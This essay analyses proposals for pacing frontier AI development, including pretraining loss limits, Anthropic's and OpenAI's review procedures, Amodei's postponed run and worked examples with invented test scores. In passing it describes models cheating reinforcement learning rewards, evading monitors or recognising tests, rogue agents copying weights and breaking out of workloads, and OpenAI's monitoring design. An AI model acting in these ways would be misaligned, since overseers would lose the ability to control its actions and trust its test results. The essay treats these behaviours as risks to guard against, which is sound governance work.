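A loss limit has an advantage over a limit on measured ability because reviewers can apply it to a plan. On the invented scaling curve from earlier, a limit of 1.40 would allow runs up to about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would have to shrink or delay the planned run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which has a forecast loss of 1.375. If a better method lowered the curve, the permitted compute would fall automatically, whereas lowering a fixed compute threshold would require new legislation. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz preferred perplexity to compute for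 a similar reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki acknowledged. Losses are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to any particular dangerous ability, they leave out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go.

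### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with the company's own loss curve. He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and shared its aim, which he described as avoiding "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI systems that build ever better successors while people lose control of the process. But he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

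Loss doesn't capture the abilities that reinforcement learning adds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which a limit on loss would have treated as the same model despite the large gap in their abilities.

Companies can also manipulate the number. According to oaoage, Kaplan pointed to the company's training setup and the format of the evaluation. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity. More subtly, a model could give one token in every thousand a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, which would raise its average loss by about 0.09. A model with a true loss of 0.68 would then appear to have a loss of 0.77, which is outside the range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities.

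Kaplan's last objection is that companies would respond to a limit by scaling up reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". The danger is plausible, because reinforcement learning rewards results and can teach a model to cheat to get them, as it did in Anthropic's experiment with Opus 4.8. It is less clear how much a limit would increase its use, since companies are already expanding it as fast as they can, although a limit would presumably free some chips and researchers for it.

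*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) presented Kaplan's reply as a verdict that the limit wouldn't work. Kaplan had put it more mildly, saying that a complete system for pacing AI would have to mitigate these drawbacks. Pachocki had also written of "other measurements", so the two companies disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss.

Kaplan wants to track a model's overall ability alongside its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants evaluators embedded in the companies, and offered to share data with OpenAI and others. The three measures are closer than loss to the dangers people worry about, but they are much harder to use in advance. Nobody can measure a model's skill at evading monitors until the model exists, and even then it may recognise the test. Anthropic and METR have already struggled to agree on how much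 research at Anthropic had sped up. Kaplan's measures would work better than loss for deciding what to do with a finished model, but worse for deciding whether to start pretraining one.

### How outsiders responded

Most outside reactions were favourable, with reservations. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around". Mowshowitz thought it covered at most half of progress but was still highly useful. He also complained that Anthropic preferred capability evaluations but did not name a concrete alternative. Kaplan replied four days later and answered at least part of that complaint.

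Others doubted the measurements. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, but OpenAI admits that it kept only a small amount of text out of training for the test. Models also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Because each company measures loss on its own code, Kaplan says people can compare the slopes of the curves but not their heights. A common limit of, say, 0.70 would therefore mean something different at each company.

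Larsen and colleagues think this problem is easy to solve, because a third party could build a shared dataset and test every company's models on it. They are more worried about gaming. Auditors could read the training code and data, and briefly train a suspect model to bring out ability the company had hidden. But it may be unclear what counts as gaming if a company changes its training objective (for example, to predicting several tokens at once) for other reasons.

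Larsen and colleagues also worry that researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods during a limit, and that someone could steal those methods or use them all at once later. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a company would come out of a six-month limit with methods about 2.4 times as efficient as its old ones. That alone would add nearly 8 points on the invented hacking test, so the first run after a limit lifts should have an unusually wide forecast range. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well. They support the proposal even without that, because the extra time is worth having unless the later burst of progress does enough harm to outweigh it.

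How much a limit on loss would delay AI progress depends on how much progress companies can make by improving what they do after pretraining. If Ivanov's estimate holds for the leading companies, the limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build more capable systems despite the limit. If they are right, the limit will fail at its main purpose unless companies also set alert levels for what their models can do after reinforcement learning.

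Someone would also have to decide whether a company had kept to the limit. Pachocki's post doesn't say who, and Altman and Brockman's essay names no outside verifier. For METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, the company could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether the findings depended significantly on what was missing. An evaluator with similar rights could check a forecast loss against the small runs it was based on and protect the company's methods by announcing only whether the planned run was within the limit.

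## Combining checks from proposal to release

Forecasts, tests and limits protect a company only if they come in a sensible order and someone can stop the work at each step. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) argued that tests for dangerous abilities should inform decisions about training, deployment and security. Companies and governments have since introduced or proposed most of the necessary checks, though usually only one or two at a time. A full procedure would combine them as follows.

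| Stage | What happens | Closest existing rule or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Register | The job system records every run before it gets chips | Anthropic's plan to log all its critical AI development |
| 2. Screen | Software flags runs by compute, data, reward, starting model or tools | OpenAI's rules for any work involving Astra |
| 3. Forecast | The team states what it expects a flagged run to produce | Estimated dates for reaching higher risk tiers, under the EU Code of Practice |
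| 4. Conditions | Reviewers set security measures and test dates, or delay the start | Anthropic's postponed pretraining run |
| 5. Tests during the run | Staff test snapshots, and monitors check the model's actions | The EU Code's lighter tests and OpenAI's monitoring |
| 6. Review before internal use | A small group tests the model before other staff get it | Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview |
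| 7. Review of results | Reviewers decide on wider use, release and further training | Anthropic's Risk Reports and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
| 8. Correction | Staff change the screen and the tests after a surprise | OpenAI's new tests after a pause in 2026 |

### Before the run starts

The register comes first because every later check depends on it. If the job system automatically creates an entry when a team asks for chips, nobody can avoid a review by failing to mention a run. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, has a similar aim, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything". The company plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or models, and training that conflicts with the company's public constitution for its models. Searching a log afterwards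 protects less than a register that can block a job before it starts, but the log would contain most of the same facts.

OpenAI's screening shows how a test result on a model can trigger precautions for later work with it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It began to require monitoring whenever the model used tools, and its strictest security for any work involving Astra. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that level. Waiting for that conclusion would have delayed the extra precautions by 25 days.

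The EU's Code of Practice contains a loose forecast requirement. Companies that sign it sort risks into tiers and estimate when their models will reach the higher ones, and METR (2025) has published a template framework with a section for these estimates. The estimates cover a company's models in general, so reviewers would still need a separate forecast for each flagged run. The code's safety chapter also applies to few companies; its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, according to *AI Act Documents*.

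For reinforcement learning, OpenAI wants a fuller argument than a forecast. Its September guidelines describe safety cases as a goal, and cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make these safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

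Reviewers can then attach conditions to the run. For example, OpenAI now designs its research networks so that a model breaking out of one workload doesn't automatically gain access to the internet or other internal networks. Such a condition is especially valuable because it still helps when the forecast is wrong.

### While the run is under way

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes model evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle". Companies run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of compute or a change in who can use the model. They complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market, and monitoring continues afterwards, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

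Anthropic's experience supports dividing the work this way. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because frequent testing was making teams less thorough. Running lightweight tests every few days and thorough ones at a few important points would avoid that problem. The Frontier Model Forum hopes that better automated tests and training metrics will identify worrying models before companies invest in expensive assessments.

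Companies also need to watch what a model does when nobody is testing it. OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

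Even if a committee acts within an hour, a thief or a rogue agent could already have copied a terabyte of weights, which takes about 13 minutes over a fast connection. The company therefore also needs limits on outgoing traffic, which reviewers can impose before the run.

### Before staff use the model

Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview is the clearest example of a check before internal use, but version 3.4 of its policy doesn't explicitly require such a check. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions. If the company determines that an internal model poses significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than models it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. In its next Risk Report, it must explain how it decided to use the model internally and whether the decision still seems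 reasonable.

Mowshowitz considers the lack of a mandatory check the policy's most important omission: "There is no pre-deployment gate mechanism here." The criticism applies to public release as well as internal use. Anthropic argues that it can't commit to strict limits on its own, because if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This argument could justify releasing a model when competitors already have something similar, but it is a much weaker reason to leave out a one-day internal review, which Anthropic has shown it can do.

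The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* required a review of the safety case before external launch if a model had reached one of the framework's capability thresholds. For the thresholds on automated AI research, it also required this review before large-scale internal use.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, welcomed the prominence the framework gave to the risk of misaligned models inside the company, but objected that it generally doesn't state how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Without a standard of proof, reviewers can reach almost any decision and still comply with the framework.

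### Reviewing the results and learning from them

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers the company's public models and any internal models significantly riskier than those in earlier reports, including any that do large-scale research autonomously. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve the report and decide whether development or deployment can continue, then notify the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the case for continuing depends heavily on competitors' models being risky too, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

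Outside reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, so they may be commenting on a decision the company has already made. Anthropic wants to move towards completing outside reviews before the board's review. The policy requires an outside review if the Trust asks for one, or if a report omits important evidence and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. The second condition is now easier to meet. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently said it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research.

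OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. This division is sensible, since it lets reviewers see whether the company considers a model safe because it lacks an ability or because a filter blocks that ability. If the safety argument depends on a filter, someone has to keep checking that the filter is on.

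According to the law firm Kennedys, the EU Code requires companies to reassess their whole safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is inadequate. At the current rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so the annual deadline is much less useful than the duty to reassess sooner.

Some problems will get past all of these checks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. A company with a register could also search for other runs with the same data, reward or starting model and test those.

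### Anthropic's June proposal

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a law that would require large AI developers to test their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. The results would help determine what they could release. The law would cover developers of models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Within six months of the law's enactment, these developers would also need an independent evaluator with access to their most capable models and unredacted risk reports.

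Anthropic offered several options for blocking dangerous models without recommending one. An agency might be able to fine a developer, forbid it to deploy more models until it fixed a violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, the law could bar the agency from acting on its own risk assessment and require it to show that a required report or evaluation was missing or inadequate, or that an assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

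The size requirement protects start-ups, but a well-funded one could train a model well above the compute threshold and remain exempt, even if the model was as dangerous as a large company's. Renting chips for a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $35 million at the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used.

The proposal also places stronger controls on deployment than on training. Risk reports would have to cover substantially riskier internal models, but Anthropic's summary of the plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, applies the blocking power to deployment. An agency could block the release of a dangerous model without having any authority over the training run that produced it.

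### The run that Anthropic postponed

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), asked for earlier checks in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and limits on the pace of frontier development. According to Constantin, companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Ortutay reports that Amodei also wants the law to block training or deployment above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

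Amodei announced at the same time that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted more time to protect the model's weights against theft and to work on its alignment. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), neither an incident nor a credible concern that one was coming had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

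This is a real example of an input trigger causing a delay. The new model didn't exist yet, so there were no test results for it. Anthropic knew only that it was planning a more powerful model and wanted better protection in place first.

The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had moved in recent months. Constantin reports that they included several of its most senior capabilities leads, and that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, which delayed some launches. Rojas adds that it limited full internal deployment of one frontier model until staff had tested it further.

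Finally, Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei described this as an experiment and said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). For the law, he suggested an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could increase substantially.

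### How much difference a wait makes

One way to judge the length of a wait is by how much the best models would normally improve in that time. The table below gives the growth in their time horizon at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. That growth doesn't measure how much the wait slows research, because staff can keep using the previous model. If research goes r times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of T days delays progress by

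delay = T × (1 − 1/r)

| Wait | Normal growth in time horizon | A 27-hour horizon becomes | Delay if the new model makes research 20% faster | Delay if it doubles the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | 29.5 hours | 2.3 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 46% | 39.5 hours | 10 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 77% | 47.7 hours | 15 days | 45 days |

A 14-day wait therefore hardly slows research unless the new model is much more useful than the last. The mathematician Olle Häggström made a similar complaint in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He imagined six more generations of Claude before people lost control, and calculated that the waits would delay that loss by 84 days at most. That assumed no progress during each wait. If each new model made research 20% faster and staff kept using the old one in the meantime, six waits would add only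 14 days.

Waits also give reviewers time to work. Deeper tests of a potentially dangerous model take a few days to a couple of weeks, so 14 days is often just enough for the company's own evaluators. It is too short for outside reviewers, who have 30 days to comment under Anthropic's policy. Sixty days would allow two weeks of testing, a month of outside review and about two weeks to act on the findings. Giving reviewers this time seems a better argument for Amodei's longer figure than delaying research.

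The 14-day rule is narrow as well. Staff can still use a new model for other work, such as writing product code, so the rule can't replace a review before internal use. Anthropic also has to decide which models advance the frontier and which research aims to make models more capable.

### Objections to the plans

Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, whatever its competitors do. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks AI can be built safely. This dispute is about how dangerous the technology is, and better-designed reviews won't settle it. But someone who agrees with Häggström should still prefer a 60-day wait to a 14-day one. Most of the other objections are about how the reviews are designed.

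A common suspicion is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to suit itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, notes that Amodei is asking the government to impose his proposals on every frontier company, and that the proposals have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. Companies that already have embedded evaluators and extensive logs would find these rules cheaper to follow.

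However, parts of the plan would be odd choices for a company seeking protection. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, strongly agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). The June size requirement also spares small competitors. Capture is probably a more serious risk in details such as who licenses evaluators and what counts as an adequate test.

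Those details also determine who sets the criteria. Anthropic admits companies may disagree widely about what good risk assessment looks like. Its chief executive and scaling officer propose changes to its policy for the board to approve. Under the June plan, an agency might be unable to act on its own view of the risk, so the independent evaluator's judgement would matter a great deal. Anthropic warns that developers might seek out lenient evaluators. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones, particularly in high-stakes cases. Random assignment seems worth adopting early, since it costs little and removes an evaluator's incentive to please the next client.

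The postponed run depends even more on the company's own judgement. Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will decide whether it has made enough progress to start. Amodei himself warned that big tech companies shouldn't be trusted to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). He also argues that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a real sacrifice, since at the current doubling time the best models' time horizon would normally grow about 30% in six weeks. It would be more convincing as a safety measure if Anthropic published what security and alignment work has to be finished before January and let its embedded evaluators confirm that the work was done.

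Smaller experiments have continued during the delay, and Amodei expects them to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. If methods become six times as efficient each year, six weeks of research makes them about 23% more efficient. On the invented hacking test, where scores rise 6 points per doubling of effective compute, this would add about 1.8 points. The gain is small, but the team should update its forecast before the postponed run begins.

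Banning small experiments would also slow safety work, such as the smaller runs OpenAI used to test its safeguards while its largest run was on hold. A better rule would allow small runs but require them to go through the same register and screen.

The shortage of reviewers is a practical problem. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet, and suggests government or pooled industry funding to build one. If 5 to 15 companies each produced two to four risk reports a year, outsiders would have 10 to 60 to review. With five people working for a month on each, that would take only roughly 4 to 25 full-time reviewers, but it is hard to find people who understand frontier models and have no financial interest in the companies. Embedding evaluators in every company would require many more.

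### A large pretraining run

Suppose a company plans the 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP run from the earlier examples, with four times the effective compute of its last flagship model, which scored 46 on the invented hacking test. The test's capability threshold is 70.

Once in the register, the run exceeds the company's screening line of 10²⁴ FLOP. It also exceeds the EU's threshold, so the company has to notify the European Commission. At 6 points per doubling, the team forecasts a score of 58 for the finished model, with a 90% range of 50 to 66. The team puts the chance of the score crossing its threshold at 3%, somewhat higher than the curve implies, to allow for the curve being wrong.

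The expected score is above the company's alert level of about 50, so reviewers ask whether the safeguards for the threshold will be ready. They find that the training machines have no limit on outgoing traffic. They postpone the run for six weeks while security staff fix this, and other jobs use the chips in the meantime.

Pretraining then takes 52 days. The loss stays close to the forecast, and tests of snapshots along the way find nothing unusual. The reinforcement learning that follows gets its own entry, forecast and safety documentation, and the finished model scores 61. A small group tests it for a day before anyone else can use it. Reviewers then let other staff use it with narrow permissions, but keep it out of capabilities research for 60 days.

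The score is within the forecast range and below the threshold, so the company can consider a release. But testers find that the misuse filter lets through 10% of dangerous requests instead of the intended 1%, so reviewers delay the release until the filter works. They also limit further training because, with an allowance of 8.2 points for error, a model that scores 61 can grow by only (70 − 61 − 8.2) / 6 = 0.13 doublings, or about 10%, before the company needs the stronger safeguards.

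In this case, the compute screen brought in reviewers early enough to fix the security problem before there was anything to steal. The final tests caught the faulty filter, which no training plan would have revealed.

### A cheap reinforcement learning run that surprises everyone

The bug-fixing run from earlier uses a fiftieth of the last flagship's compute, so the compute screen doesn't flag it. A screen for the starting model does, because the run applies a new reward to a strong coding model. The team makes the same forecast as before, with an upper limit of 48 for hacking. A reviewer reads the plan, finds nothing wrong and approves it on the condition that the machines stay isolated and other staff test a snapshot every five days.

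| Check | What it finds | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Compute screen | Nothing | 0 |
| Starting-model screen | A new reward on a strong model, so the team must make a forecast | 0 |
| Review of the forecast | Nothing alarming | 0 |
| First snapshot test | A hacking score of 46, within the forecast range | 5 |
| Second snapshot test | A hacking score of 62, far above the range, so the run pauses | 10 |

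Neither the screen nor the reviewer identified the danger, but the screen made the team produce a forecast and a test schedule. The second snapshot contradicted that forecast two days before the model would have become able to break into hardened systems.

If nobody had tested the snapshots, training would have finished on day 20, and the model would already have had the ability. A review before internal use would have kept the model from staff until the hacking evaluation finished on day 28. The model would have been dangerous for 16 days, but it would have been on isolated machines with no ordinary users. If that review had also been missing, staff would have used the model from day 21 until reviewers restricted access on day 30, as in the original example.

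A 14-day wait would have kept the model out of capabilities research until day 34, by which time reviewers would have restricted access to it. But the company might not have applied the wait at all, since a cheap bug-fixing model doesn't look like a frontier advance until someone tests it for hacking. It would be safer to apply the wait to every new model by default and lift it early for those whose tests show nothing new.

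After the pause on day 10, the company has a snapshot that is already above its alert level. Reviewers move it to more secure storage and allow no further training until they understand the jump. Investigators search the register and find 14 other runs with the same reward. They test the latest snapshot of each, and two also score far above their forecasts. The original screen had missed both because they came from weaker starting models.

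The company therefore changes its screen to flag any run with this reward, whatever model it starts from, and tests those runs every two days. If 30 of its 1,000 runs a year use the reward and the old screen would have missed them all, reviewers will have about 86 flagged runs a year instead of 56. They can drop the rule if a year of tests finds no problems.
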